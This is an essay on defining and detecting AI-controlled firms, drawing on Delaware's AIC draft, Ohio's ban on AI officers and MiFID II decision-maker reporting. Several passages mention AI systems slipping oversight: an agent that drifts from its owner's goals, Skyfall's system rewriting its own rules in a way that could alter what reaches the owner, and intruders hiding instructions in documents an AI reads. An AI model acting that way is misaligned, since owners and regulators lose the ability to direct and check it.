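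The comparison with ownership has a more serious flaw. Anyone with the share register can count shares, but no register lists the bad proposals that a chief executive would have refused. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vagueness separates uncertainty that comes from a concept, such as obesity, from uncertainty that comes from limited means of testing for it. A legislature can remove the first kind by setting a threshold, for example by requiring that a supervisor would refuse at least 80 of 100 seriously bad proposals, but this wouldn't make it easier to test whether a supervisor meets the threshold. Firm R is a clear case on any sensible threshold, but it would still be hard to detect.

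This rejoinder has limits. Courts regularly apply standards that can't be expressed as a number, such as recklessness, and the British tax tribunals were able to apply a "minimum information" standard. A company could also estimate its executive's score by planting errors. But making that estimate takes work and judgement, unlike reading a percentage off a share register.

### Adding decisions up

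Even if everyone agreed on which decisions were AI-directed, classifying the firm would still require a way to add them up. Suppose a retailer's AI system sets 10,000 prices in a year, each worth $300, and nobody reviews them. The board takes 12 decisions, worth $7 million in total, and supervises every one. The AI system then directs 99.9 per cent of the firm's 10,012 decisions by number, but only 30 per cent by value, or $3 million out of $10 million. Under a law with a threshold of one half, the firm would count as AI-controlled if decisions were measured by number but not if they were measured by value.

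The AI system's share of decisions by number depends heavily on what counts as one decision. If the retailer counts each weekly price list as a decision, the AI system directs 52 of 64, or 81 per cent. If it counts the year's pricing as one policy, the share falls to one of 13, or 8 per cent, though customers pay the same prices.

Relabelling affects the total by value less, but a single unread approval can change it greatly. If one of the board's 12 decisions was a $4 million warehouse that the system recommended and the board approved without reading the proposal, the AI-directed share rises from 30 to 70 per cent by value but stays at 99.9 per cent by number. Measuring by value therefore reflects the kind of approval that matters most, but only if somebody already knows that nobody read the proposal.

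The "value" of a decision can also mean either the money it concerns or the difference it makes. Suppose a badly chosen price typically wastes 10 per cent of its $300, while a bad choice by the board wastes only 2 per cent of the sum involved, because most of the board's decisions renew contracts that any board would renew. Then $300,000 is at stake in the prices and $140,000 in the board's decisions, so the AI system directs 68 per cent of the total. This is probably the best of these measures in principle but the least practical, because the accounts don't record what a different choice would have cost.

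None of these totals reflects how hard a mistake would be to reverse. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes whether a human must approve an action from whether anyone can undo it. The retailer can correct a price within hours but might need months to resell a warehouse.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a classifier to list the meaningful decisions in about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code, and attribute each to the user or the agent. On average, users made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions (what to do) and 20 per cent of the execution decisions (how to do it).

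Combining those averages into one figure recreates the retailer's problem. The human would make 45 per cent of the decisions in a session with ten planning and ten execution decisions, but 25 per cent in a session with ten and 90, even though the human's role in planning would be the same. The study also covers coding sessions rather than companies, and it leaves out non-interactive use, which probably involves humans least. Still, its separation of planning from execution is more informative than any single percentage.

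A law could list the decisions that count instead of relying on totals. The American ownership rules already do something like this by including major spending and the choice of business lines. Under such a law, the retailer would be human-controlled if its board really supervised those decisions. The list would work much less well for a trading firm, whose business consists of thousands of small purchases and sales.

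### Four definitions and six firms

Definitions of an AI-controlled firm could rest on at least four different things:

- *Title*: an AI system formally holds a post such as director or manager.
- *Function*: an AI system does most of the work of running the firm. *AI is the Strategy* (2025) defines an "autonomous business model" roughly this way, as one that AI agents primarily carry out "with minimal ongoing human intervention".
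- *Influence*: the AI system's output largely determines what the firm does.
- *Readiness to refuse*: no person would refuse a bad proposal from the system on an important matter.

The table applies them to six firms. A "yes" means the firm counts as AI-controlled. The AI system both plans the business and carries out the plans at every firm except the one where the executive only drafts with AI and the one that trades.

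| Firm | Title | Function | Influence | Readiness to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An executive drafts with AI but makes the decisions | No | No | Probably not | No |
| An executive approves everything but would refuse a bad plan | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| An executive approves everything unread | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An owner sets a goal and leaves | Only if the owner gives the AI a post | Yes | Yes | Yes |
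| AI trades and humans arrange the borrowing | No | Partly | Unclear | Yes for trades, no for loans |
| A nominee takes a fee to sign for an AI | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An AI's formal title would be an easy test of whether it controls a firm, provided the law looked at the legal post and ignored publicity. In 2014 a Hong Kong venture capital firm announced that it had appointed an algorithm called Vital to its board, but Armour and Eidenmüller (2020) note in *Self-Driving Corporations?* that Vital was legally only an observer. A definition by title would miss firms where a human nominee holds the post on an AI's behalf, or where humans approve an AI's decisions without reading them. It would also include a firm whose human directors outvoted their AI director every time. Any firm could avoid the definition by keeping a human in the post.

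Tests based on function or influence handle the nominee and the absent owner better. But like the British rule about recommendations that shareholders almost always follow, they also cover firms whose executive would refuse a bad plan but has never received one. Influence is also hard to rule out when the executive uses AI only for drafting, because whoever writes the first draft often decides which options appear in it.

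A careful executive differs from one who approves decisions without reading them only in being ready to refuse. Evidence from Claude Code suggests why the number of approvals is a poor measure of that readiness. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users let the agent run instead of approving each step, but interrupt more often when something seems unusual. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the rise in interruptions as modest. Even so, if we counted only approvals, these users would seem to be giving up control, when some of them had only changed how they exercise it.

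Only the definition based on title clearly classifies the trading firm. Suppose its staff borrow $9 for every $1 of the owners' money and the AI system chooses the trades. A 10 per cent fall in the value of what it buys would wipe out the owners' money. The staff decided how much a bad trade could lose and the AI system decided which trades to make, so there is no good answer to which of them controls the firm. An outsider would learn more by asking separately who decides the trades and who decides the borrowing than by asking whether AI controls the firm.

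### Whose aims the AI serves

An AI system that runs a firm gets its aims from somewhere, so the term "AI-controlled" can mislead about who controls the firm. Armour and Eidenmüller expected goal-setting to become the centre of the debate about AI and company law. They distinguished AI that assists or augments human decisions from AI that replaces people at the top of a company, and thought such replacement would happen first in subsidiaries with very limited functions. If an owner sets such a firm's goal and then leaves, the owner still has some control over it. A narrow goal preserves more control, because "sell these three products at these prices" rules out far more courses of action than "double the revenue".

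Skyfall's system shows how this control can weaken. *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes two of the system's software agents passing a website update back and forth because neither took responsibility for it. The system eventually changed its own rules, and a coordinating agent now settles such disputes. That was a sensible repair to an internal routine, but a system with the same freedom over its spending rules could change which decisions reached the owner.

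Naming the AI model in a filing wouldn't reveal the firm's aims. *How to Count AIs* (2026) gives the example of two copies of Claude, one told to book a flight to Istanbul and the other a flight to Copenhagen, which might cooperate or compete. If one of them controlled a company, it would have to decide how much power to share with the other. Control could therefore pass from one copy to another with different aims while the company's human signatory stayed the same.

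The aims could come from several people whom the same filings would hide:

- An owner might write the instructions, in which case an ownership register probably names the right person.
- A supplier might change the system in an update and shift the decisions of every firm that uses it.
- An intruder might hide instructions in a document that the system reads, without the owner or the supplier knowing.

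The system's aims may also be an accident of training that nobody chose. One way to tell these cases apart is to ask whose change of mind would change what the firm does. An absent owner who could redirect the system with one email still has power over the firm, even though no one supervises its decisions. If the system would ignore the email, an ownership register that names the owner as the controller is misleading.

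Even if a record shows that every action had an approver, a person might not have been involved. Feng and colleagues define a "user" as a human or an AI that makes the initial request, so one AI agent could approve another's actions. A disclosure form would have to specify human approval.

### Clear definitions and useful ones

Defining AI-controlled firms by title is clearest, but it misses most of the firms people worry about. Defining them by whether a person is ready to refuse the software's decisions describes the worry best, but it depends on what someone would have done. A compromise would be to define them by permissions, so that a firm was AI-controlled if its software could take certain listed actions, such as borrowing or buying property, without a human's approval. An inspector could check that in the software's settings.

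Feng and colleagues propose an "autonomy certificate" that could support such a rule. An outside body would test an agent and certify the highest level of autonomy at which it may operate, and the developer would have to renew the certificate after changing the agent's tools or surroundings. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) cites the standard levels of driving automation as proof that regulation can be based on such scales. But those levels describe what a car is designed to do, so a car's level stays the same even if its driver falls asleep.

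The permissions rule has the same limit. It would include the firm whose owner left, and the trading firm if trades were on the list. It would exclude the firm with the nominee and the firm whose executive approves without reading, since a human clicks "approve" in both. H and R use the same system, so they would hold the same certificate.

None of these definitions is both clear enough to use on a form and close enough to the concern about AI directing a firm's decisions. A firm chooses its own titles, permissions and approval clicks, so it can easily report them, but it can also arrange them to suggest human supervision. A legislature might still use permissions to identify firms that run openly on AI and, when someone challenges a signature, leave courts to decide whether the signer was ready to refuse.

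## Laws and bills that define a company run by AI

Some legislators have started to define a company run by AI. A draft bill in Delaware would create such companies as a new legal form, while a bill in Ohio would bar AI systems from company posts. Before these bills, law professors had argued for a decade about whether software could already control an ordinary company.

### Software in control of an ordinary company

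In 2014 the law professor Shawn Bayern described a way to put software in charge of a limited liability company (LLC). An LLC's owners, called members, govern it mainly through a private contract called the operating agreement, which the law lets them fill with almost any terms. A founder could form an LLC as its only member, write into the agreement that the company will do whatever a program determines, and then resign. If the company survived the resignation, the program would control its money, property and contracts, and no human would own or manage it.

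The resignation is the difficult step because a model statute adopted by a number of states dissolves an LLC that has gone 90 days without a member. Bayern therefore has to read this as a default rule that the operating agreement can override. *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (Scherer, 2018) disputes that LLC law offers this route to software. *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern, 2019) defends Bayern's reading of the statutes. The question may stay open until someone tries the method and a court rules on it.

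Delaware's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, told a state commission that an AI agent could perhaps raise money or buy companies, but probably couldn't start an LLC because the state's rules include various "human touches", according to Government Technology. This is compatible with Bayern's method, in which a human starts the company and then leaves.

LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, accepted Bayern's argument and asked what would follow from it. The title refers to legal entities with no human controllers. LoPucki argues that a legal identity would let an algorithm hide what it is while it trades and builds up wealth. In his view, American governments in particular can't find out who controls the companies they charter, so they can't tell which ones have no human controller. He also expects competition among states for company registrations to defeat any one government's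 attempt to regulate algorithmic control.

LoPucki's claim about detection still seems right for routine filings, since American companies no longer have to report their controllers to the federal government. The claim is too strong if it covers courts, which have often worked out who really ran a company once they could demand its documents. Firm R would be harder to detect than the entities LoPucki describes, because an investigator who looked for a human controller would find one.

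Firm R doesn't need Bayern's method either. That April, LoPucki described a consensus among legal scholars that anyone could put an algorithm in control of a corporation "without violating any law". Scherer's article suggests the consensus was weaker, at least for companies with no members. But a company whose human director approves everything without reading it has a member or shareholder, a director and a valid signature, so the dispute about memberless companies doesn't affect it.

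### Delaware's artificial intelligence company

*An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a Delaware General Assembly draft dated 2 June, would create the "artificial intelligence company" (AIC). Several states already recognise businesses governed through blockchain software, but Quinn notes that Delaware's proposal stands out because it would let AI agents serve as company managers.

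An AIC would have a single owner, called the member, who could be a person or an ordinary Delaware company. The member would appoint an AI agent as manager. The draft defines an AI agent as software that perceives its environment, makes autonomous decisions and acts on "specific, predetermined goals without routine human supervision or intervention". The draft therefore combines a formal title, manager, with a description of how the software works.

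AICs could exist only in a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised trial lasting 30 months. A committee of state officials, lawyers and AI specialists would choose the participants and could exempt them from particular state rules or licences if the responsible agency agreed. Each test could last up to 24 months. An AIC could apparently deal only with other organisations, because the draft allows tests only with a "counterparty", and its definition of that term doesn't include individuals. Andon Market, the gift shop run by an AI agent, therefore probably couldn't sell to individual shoppers as an AIC.

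The draft would rule out Bayern's memberless company, since an AIC without a member dissolves. One AIC also couldn't own another. But the member could be an ordinary LLC, which Bayern thinks software can control. As the main safeguard, the company would have to give its registered agent the name and contact details of a "member representative", who must be a living human being. The public certificate would not include that name.

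### What the certificate would reveal

To form an AIC, the future member would file a certificate stating the company's name, member, registered office, registered agent and purpose. The certificate must also state that an AI agent manages the company and conducts its business, a kind of statement that ordinary filings lack. The company's name must include "AIC" or the full phrase it stands for, so even someone who never checked the register would be warned.

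The draft forbids any other information in the certificate, so a member could not state there whether they review the AI agent's decisions, such as large purchases. The certificate wouldn't name the agent, so the member could replace it with another without changing the public record. A summary of the agent's structure, abilities and training would go into the operating agreement, which the company doesn't file.

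The draft would not require a company that already runs on AI to become an AIC. Firm R could remain an ordinary corporation and truthfully file the same reports as before. LoPucki expects algorithmic entities to do best in crime and other antisocial activity, and the people behind a company used for those purposes would have the least reason to apply to a committee that includes the attorney general.

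Suppose again that 200 of 1,000 firms are AI-directed and 800 are supervised. If ten AI-directed firms and two supervised ones became AICs, an AIC certificate would raise the probability of AI direction from 20 to 83 per cent. The lack of a certificate would lower it only to about 19 per cent, because 190 AI-directed firms would be among the 988 without one. The certificate could therefore be good evidence about the few firms that filed one, but it would be almost useless for finding the other AI-directed firms.

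### The meaning of "routine"

Whether the statement in a certificate is true could depend on the word "routine", which the draft doesn't define. If a member reads every proposal and rejects the bad ones, that looks like routine supervision, so the software wouldn't be an AI agent and the certificate would be false. If a member clicks "approve" every morning without reading, that is routine but hard to call supervision, though it might still count as routine "intervention" if the software can't act without the click. A member who checks the logs each Friday, or approves only purchases above $50,000, could argue either way.

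The definition also doesn't make clear whether it concerns what the software can do or how a company uses it. Firms H and R use the same system, so if the test is capability, both have an AI agent as long as the system could run by itself, but if the test is use, the system might be an AI agent at R and an ordinary tool at H. Use seems the more natural reading, because the definition describes software that "takes actions" without routine supervision. But that reading would make the label depend on the owner's habits, which can change after the certificate is filed.

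The reference to "predetermined goals" creates another gap, because the definition poorly fits an agent that drifts from its owner's instructions and pursues its own aims, the case that worries people most. A court would probably look at the goals the member originally gave the agent, since a company could otherwise escape the law by losing control of its software.

The person who signs a filing affirms under penalty of perjury that it is accurate. Anyone who loses money by relying on a false filing can seek damages, but only from someone who knew at the time that it was false. A member with a reasonable but mistaken view of "routine" would probably not be guilty of perjury or liable for damages. A regulation could reduce this problem with a definition such as "a human reviews more than one in ten decisions before they take effect", but that would bring back the difficulty of counting decisions.

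An unusual rule in the draft makes the company itself easier to hold responsible by presuming that an AIC knows any fact its AI agent holds or can work out. If the member took over the big decisions and the agent's data showed this, the company would presumably "know" that its certificate had become inaccurate. The draft would then require the member to correct the certificate promptly, even if the member had never thought about its wording.

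It isn't obvious what the correction could say, because every AIC's certificate must state that an AI agent manages the company, and the section on amendments doesn't mention changing that statement. The member might have to go back to leaving decisions to the agent, or dissolve the company. The draft does allow one period of human management. If an AIC loses its manager, the member must run the business until a new agent takes over, and has 30 days to appoint one. During that time, the certificate would still state that an AI agent manages the company.

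### Humans who claim to be AI-run

A person who makes all the decisions might also want to register as an AIC. Like the owner of an ordinary LLC, the member would normally not have to pay the company's debts. The draft goes further by providing that, if the AIC has enough capital, its member isn't liable for what it does merely because it was the member's "instrumentality", meaning a tool for the member's own purposes. A member who secretly directed everything could still invoke that protection, unless they used the company for fraud or wilful lawbreaking, or let it do business that they knew or should have known was outside its stated purpose.

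The draft still lets other laws hold members liable for their own conduct, which gives a dishonest member another reason to attribute a harmful decision to the AI agent. A member who personally misled a supplier might be liable, but could try to avoid liability by claiming that the agent wrote the message. Exemption from a licence could be an even stronger incentive than the liability shield, because a business that only pretended to run on AI would avoid a rule that its human-run competitors had to follow.

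False claims of this kind seem unlikely to be common during the trial. The member would have to convince the committee, put in the required capital, pay a $1,000 annual tax and keep records that might expose the false claim. The risk would grow if Delaware later made AICs available to everyone and checked applications less closely. A company may exaggerate its use of AI even when doing so brings no special legal status. Presto, for example, credited its ordering system with work that people did.

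### The records behind the certificate

The draft would require much more revealing records than the certificate, but the public wouldn't see them.

| Record | What it would contain | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate of formation | The company's basic details and the statement that an AI agent manages it | Anyone |
| Operating agreement | A summary of the agent's structure, abilities and training | The company and its member, and the sandbox administrator on request |
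| Signed records of actions | What the agent did and what the member did | The member, and the state's sandbox administrator on request |
| Inputs and outputs | The information the agent received and produced | The member, and the sandbox administrator on request |
| Sandbox application and reports | The testing plan, the risks and how to shut the agent down | The sandbox authorities and the agencies they share it with |

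The Delaware General Assembly's draft requires the agent and the member to each document "any action" they take in a signed record. In principle, these records would separate what the AI did from what the human did. But the draft doesn't define "action", so a member who read a proposal and let it go ahead might not have to record anything. A member who approved a proposal without reading it could also sign the same record as one who studied it. The member's request to the agent for a cheaper building would probably be recorded, though more likely in the agent's inputs than in the signed record.

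Those inputs could be the scheme's most useful evidence. Under the draft, sandbox records include everything an AI agent receives as input or creates as output. For at least two years after leaving the sandbox, a participant must keep all records that the business ordinarily produces about the test. If H's chief executive owned an AIC, its inputs would include questions about nearby sales and instructions to drop bad proposals. If R's chief executive owned one, the only inputs from the owner would be approvals. A state inspector could compare the two sets of inputs, provided neither the agent nor the owner had invented the questions.

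The sandbox authorities could share records with other agencies and with a grand jury that subpoenaed them, but the records would be exempt from Delaware's freedom of information law. The committee could publish test results and would have to issue a final report, though the draft doesn't require the report to describe individual companies. Some secrecy is reasonable, because the records would include business plans and customers' information. But it means that a supplier or journalist who doubted an AIC's certificate would have to sue or persuade an official to look into it.

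### The dispute over the bill

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) argue for the draft in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*. John Nay runs Norm Ai, which sells AI software for legal compliance. They start from Nay's earlier claim that the law of several states doesn't clearly prevent an AI agent from operating a company without a human in charge. They think a ban would fail, and that without a legal entity for agents in America, the activity would move offshore and onto anonymous systems that no court can reach. They argue that an AIC would give people an entity to sue, capital to collect from, and a log of what the agent did.

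These advantages matter to anyone who deals with an AIC. The argument is weaker as an answer to concealment, because an owner who would move offshore to avoid the courts has little reason to volunteer for supervision in Delaware. The trial could still help indirectly, because officials who had read two years of logs from openly AI-run companies would know better what to look for when they investigated a company that claimed to have a human in charge.

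The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* notes that the two advocates are the official who would run the programme and the founder whose firm helped design it. The state also has a financial interest. Spotlight Delaware, a local news organisation, reports that company taxes and fees bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue, and that Patibanda-Sanchez called a new type of company a potentially "huge benefit" to the state. These interests fit LoPucki's prediction that states would compete for such companies, though they don't make the advocates' arguments wrong.

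Critics have focused on liability. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Financial Times that the shield looked too generous and that its supporters hadn't justified it well enough, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). The bill's main drafter, John Mark Zeberkiewicz, told Spotlight Delaware that the shield is the incentive to take part, and compared it with the protection any LLC gives its owners. The comparison is fair for ordinary debts but less convincing for harm, because the people who manage an ordinary LLC can be liable for their own wrongdoing, while an AI agent has no money of its own to pay a victim.

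The shield also gives owners a reason to file the declaration. Without some benefit, few would accept the capital rules and inspections just to declare that an AI agent runs their company. Baker's criticism therefore points to a trade-off, because a smaller shield would protect victims better but probably lead to fewer declarations.

James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, on 26 October 2026. TechSpot reports that he asked for documents on safety assessments and the industry's involvement, and warned that his investigation could lead to federal limits on state AI initiatives. Meyer's office said it was reviewing the letter. Quinn reported that, as of 19 November, nobody had introduced the bill in the General Assembly. Its supporters expect to introduce it in 2027, and it would need the votes of three-fifths of the members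 of each house.

### Ohio's ban on AI officers

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, which Representative Claggett introduced in the 2025–26 session, would not allow an AI system to "be designated, appointed, or serve as any officer, director, manager, or similar role" in a company, and would void any such appointment. It would also declare AI systems nonsentient and deny them legal personhood. The bill lapses if it doesn't pass before the session ends in December 2026.

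The ban would not change Firm R's paperwork. Delaware requires corporate directors to be human, and R has already appointed a human director and chief executive, so there is no AI appointment to void. A court could perhaps read "serve as" to cover an AI system that did a manager's job without the title. But the only stated consequence is that the appointment is void, so even that reading wouldn't change who chooses the warehouses.

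A ban on AI holding company titles could make filings less informative. The owner of a business run by AI could declare this in Delaware, but in Ohio would have to name a human who might do nothing except sign the form. Ohio would, however, have someone to hold responsible.

Another part of the bill comes closer to addressing the difference between H and R. Owners would have to maintain "proper oversight and control measures" over any AI system whose recommendations could reasonably affect people's welfare, property or safety, and failing to supervise it adequately could count as negligence. R's chief executive, who never opens the recommendations, could be found negligent if a purchase harmed someone. But the bill wouldn't require companies to report how they supervise their systems, only to notify the authorities after an incident caused death, serious injury or major property damage.

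The two states' approaches could also conflict. Ohio's ban covers "any corporation, partnership, or other legal entity" and doesn't mention where the entity was formed, while Delaware's draft provides that Delaware law governs an AIC's internal affairs. American courts usually let the state that formed a company decide who may manage it, so an AIC trading in Ohio would have a good argument that its manager was valid. An Ohio court might still refuse to recognise the manager on public policy grounds.

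Existing state laws do less to define an AI-run company. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 denied legal personhood to AI, but a human director can still follow every recommendation an AI system makes. California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, deals with responsibility instead. Baker Botts' *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense* explains that a company that develops or uses an AI system can no longer defend itself by arguing that the system, rather than the company, caused the harm. A court can reject that defence from H or R without finding out whether anyone read the recommendation. This helps people who have already been harmed, but it doesn't help a supplier or regulator learn beforehand which firm a person supervises.

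## Filings that already ask whether a person or an algorithm decided

Delaware's draft certificate would state once, at a company's formation, that an AI agent manages it. Investment firms in Europe already report similar information for each trade. Since January 2018, they have had to tell regulators which person or computer algorithm was responsible, so their filings contain more than outcomes and signatures. Their experience, and that of New York employers who must disclose some uses of automation, gives some evidence of how useful such disclosures are.

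### How a trade report identifies the decision-maker

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/590* (2017) sets out the contents of the report, and Britain kept the regulation after leaving the EU. The report has 65 fields, including the price, time, buyer and seller. Field 57 identifies the person or algorithm within the firm responsible for the investment decision, meaning the decision to buy or sell a particular share, bond or other instrument. Field 59 identifies the person or algorithm responsible for execution, which includes choosing the exchange and the conditions of the order. The preamble explains that regulators want to be able to trace whoever makes these choices, human or algorithm, because they may be responsible for market abuse. The reports go to regulators, not the public.

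Firms identify a person by a national identifier, such as a passport number with a country code, and an algorithm by a code that they assign themselves. Article 8 requires this code to be unique to each "set of code or trading strategy", whichever markets the algorithm trades in. The firm must use the code consistently for that algorithm or version and must not reuse it for another. A regulator can therefore follow a single algorithm through thousands of trades, although the code contains no information about how the algorithm works.

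These conditions suit a program with a fixed strategy better than an AI agent. Someone could change an agent's strategy overnight by giving it new instructions, without changing its software. Article 8 doesn't settle whether the agent would then need a new code. If the firm kept the old one, a regulator would see a single algorithm whose behavior had changed without explanation.

Fields 58 and 60 give the country of the branch that supervised the person responsible, and firms leave them blank when an algorithm was responsible. The report has no field for an algorithm's supervision, so a regulator who finds trades under an algorithm's code can't tell from the reports whether anyone was supervising it.

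Firms complete field 57 only when they trade for themselves or manage a client's money at their own discretion, so it normally stays blank when the client chose the trade. Firms must always complete field 59. If the client dictated how to carry out the trade, the firm enters the default value NORE to show that nobody within the firm was responsible.

### A trader who approves every suggestion

*Transaction reporting, order record keeping and clock synchronisation under MiFID II* (2016), published by the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's national regulators, explains how to complete the fields in a transaction report. In one example, a person called Trader 1 is primarily responsible for Investment Firm X's decision to buy an instrument, so the firm enters Trader 1's national identifier in field 57. In another, an algorithm with the code 4567EFZ is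 responsible for executing the firm's purchase, so the firm enters that code in field 59. Together, the examples describe an ordinary arrangement in which a person chooses what to buy and software works out how to buy it.

Suppose that a second algorithm now suggests every purchase, and Trader 1 approves each suggestion with a click. For execution, Article 9 requires the firm to determine whether the person or the algorithm was primarily responsible in such mixed cases, using criteria it set in advance. For investment decisions, Article 8 requires such criteria only when more than one *person* took part. Regulators have filled this gap by applying the same test to investment decisions. ESMA tells firms to enter an algorithm's code in field 57 if the algorithm was primarily responsible. Britain's markets regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA, 2026), spells out the test for combinations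 of people and algorithms in its new rules on order records.

"Primarily responsible" has no further definition, and for execution ESMA expressly leaves the question to each firm's "governance model". Firm X could name Trader 1 if its criterion is who gave final approval, or the algorithm if its criterion is who proposed the trade.

Two passages in the guidelines support naming the trader. ESMA states that recommendations and advice are not investment decisions, so a client who buys what a firm recommends has still made the decision. In its section on execution, it also defines "algorithm" as a system that executes transactions automatically without human intervention. Neither passage is about software advising a firm's own trader, but a firm that named Trader 1 could reasonably rely on both.

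The table assumes that Firm X trades with its own money, except in the last row, where it acts for a client.

| What happens | Field 57 (investment decision) | Field 59 (execution) |
|---|---|---|
| Trader 1 chooses a share and how to buy it | Trader 1 | Trader 1 |
| Trader 1 chooses a share and an algorithm buys it | Trader 1 | 4567EFZ |
| One algorithm chooses a share and another buys it, with no human involved | Code of the first algorithm | 4567EFZ |
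| An algorithm suggests a share, Trader 1 checks the analysis and approves, and another algorithm buys it | Probably Trader 1 | 4567EFZ |
| The same, but Trader 1 approves without reading | Probably Trader 1 | 4567EFZ |
| A client takes Firm X's advice and dictates every detail of the trade | Blank | NORE |

The careful trader and the careless one get identical entries. Choosing the other criterion wouldn't help, because the algorithm's code would then appear in field 57 for both traders. So if Firm H and Firm R were European investment firms, even this unusually detailed filing wouldn't distinguish them.

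It would separate both from a firm that let its software trade alone. The trading firm discussed earlier, where AI chose the trades and humans arranged the borrowing, would have to enter an algorithm's code for every trade. Its reports would show that AI directs its trading without implying that AI controls the whole firm.

In a trade report, a recommendation doesn't count as a decision, however often the trader follows it. The European court took almost the opposite approach to SCHUFA, a credit agency whose scores it counted as decisions because lenders drew strongly on them.

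Firm X could write a stricter criterion, such as naming the trader only if its logs showed that the trader had opened the analysis before approving, and naming the algorithm otherwise. The trader could still open the analysis without reading it, but this rule would at least tie field 57 to some evidence of review. The regulation seems to allow such a rule, but gives firms no particular reason to adopt it.

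### Algorithms from outside the firm

Many firms that use AI will get it from a supplier. ESMA's *Transaction reporting* (2020) covers a similar case, in which Firm A trades through an execution algorithm provided by Firm B. Firm A must identify which of its own people or algorithms was primarily responsible for *using* Firm B's algorithm. It must not enter the code for Firm B's algorithm, which Firm B enters in its own report.

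That works well as long as both firms file. ESMA also said that Firm A's report would stay the same if Firm B weren't an investment firm and had no duty to report. No report would then have to include the outside algorithm's code. By the same reasoning, a fund that rented its AI system from a technology company might report only the employee who switched it on. Whether a rented system counts as an algorithm "within" the firm could depend on how the fund installs and runs it, which has little to do with who chooses the trades.

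### Naming the boss

Before the rules took effect, practitioners noticed that "responsible" could mean someone far from the decision. In *Investment and Execution Decision Maker* (2017), a discussion on an electronic-trading forum, Carl Erdly observed that a head of trading is responsible for everything the team executes, so in theory a firm could name management in both fields. Silvano Stagni accepted this for investment decisions but thought the person responsible for execution had to be whoever organised it.

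The FCA's *Market Watch 74* (2023) reports that some firms identified the individual trader or portfolio manager behind each trade, while others named a head of desk, a head of trading or another senior manager. The FCA said its monitoring works best with detailed information about who made each decision, and challenged firms to consider whether it was appropriate to name managers with "limited practical involvement". It didn't say how many firms named senior managers, or call the practice a breach. Naming a manager wasn't necessarily a lie, since the manager was responsible in one ordinary sense of the word.

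The practice also destroys one of the most useful features of the data. Because the reports contain names and times, a regulator could count how many decisions each person supposedly made, much as the number of denials at Cigna showed how little time its doctors could have spent on them. A trader named for 5,000 separate investment decisions in an eight-hour day would have had less than six seconds for each. But if the name belonged to the head of a desk with 20 traders, each of them might have made 250 decisions and spent nearly two minutes on each. (The regulator would also have to group the trades first, because one decision to buy a million shares can produce hundreds of transactions.)

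To check the reports for accuracy, regulators require firms to compare their own trading records with samples of the data the regulator received, and to report any errors they find. According to the FCA, 745 firms requested such data in 2022, up from 451 in 2018, although some of the firms it contacted hadn't known they could. In 2022, 346 firms notified the FCA of errors or omissions in their reports. This comparison can reveal a mistyped passport number or the wrong trader's name, but not that the named trader never thought about the trade, because the firm's own records would name that trader too.

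### What the reforms of 2025 and 2026 keep

Identifying people this precisely is expensive. The FCA's *Improving the UK transaction reporting regime* (2025) estimates that firms spend £493 million a year on these reports in Britain, and proposes cutting the fields from 65 to 52. The decision-maker fields caused particular trouble for trading venues, which must report for some firms, many of them foreign, that don't file their own reports. According to JD Supra's *Improving UK Transaction Reporting*, collecting details of the individuals who made these firms' decisions had discouraged market participation and led to frequent errors.

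The final rules, which take effect on 3 April 2028, keep the distinction between people and algorithms. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes policy statement in relation to transaction reporting* (2026) explains that in these cases venues will be able to enter a new code, NPEX, to show that a natural person made the decision, without identifying the person. If an algorithm made it, they will still have to identify the algorithm.

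Some respondents wanted the FCA to go further and stop collecting decision-makers' details in venues' order records altogether. They argued that the data was burdensome to collect and sensitive to store, and that the regulator could always ask for it. The FCA kept the requirement for firms that file their own transaction reports, because it wants to link those reports to the orders behind them. Fields 57 and 59 therefore remain in Britain for those firms.

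NPEX is probably the closest any current rulebook comes to a box marked "a human decided this". The reform makes the answer easier to give and avoids storing the person's passport number. But the venue knows only what the trading firm tells it, and the reform makes that harder to check because, without a name, nobody can count the decisions attributed to one person or know whom to interview.

ESMA's *Final Report On RTS 22 on transaction data reporting under Art. 26* (2025) proposes no changes to the existing standards because ESMA decided to review the EU's overlapping reporting systems together. ESMA has until March 2028 to report on how to combine them, and the current fields continue to apply in the meantime.

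### The flag on American futures orders

American futures exchanges use a simpler marker. CME Group, the largest operator, requires electronic orders to carry a flag showing whether they were manual or automated. Broadly, an order is manual if a person types it in and it goes directly to the exchange in one piece, and automated if a computer system generates it or manages how it reaches the exchange.

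The flag combines the two questions that the European fields separate. A trader might spend a week researching a wheat contract and then use an algorithm to execute the order, which would be flagged as automated. Another might type in whatever an AI system suggests without reading its analysis, and that order would be flagged as manual. Anyone who took the flag as a sign of human judgement would be wrong about both traders. This is a good reason not to copy the flag into a law about who runs a company, though it is a weak criticism of a flag meant for monitoring how orders arrive.

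The flag has the advantage of being part of the order, so the firm has to choose a value before anyone has complained about the trade. The exchange can also compare that value with the speed and pattern of the firm's other orders. For example, it could easily spot 50 orders entered in one second and marked as manual.

### New York City's hiring tools

Outside trading, disclosure rules usually require the filer to judge how much a tool influenced people's decisions. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers software that employers use to choose whom to hire or promote. FairNow's *What Is the NYC AI Hiring Law?* explains that a tool is covered if its output, such as a score, is the only or most significant criterion, or overrides a human decision. The employer must then have an independent auditor test the tool for race and gender bias every year. The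 employer must also publish the results and post a notice with the job listing.

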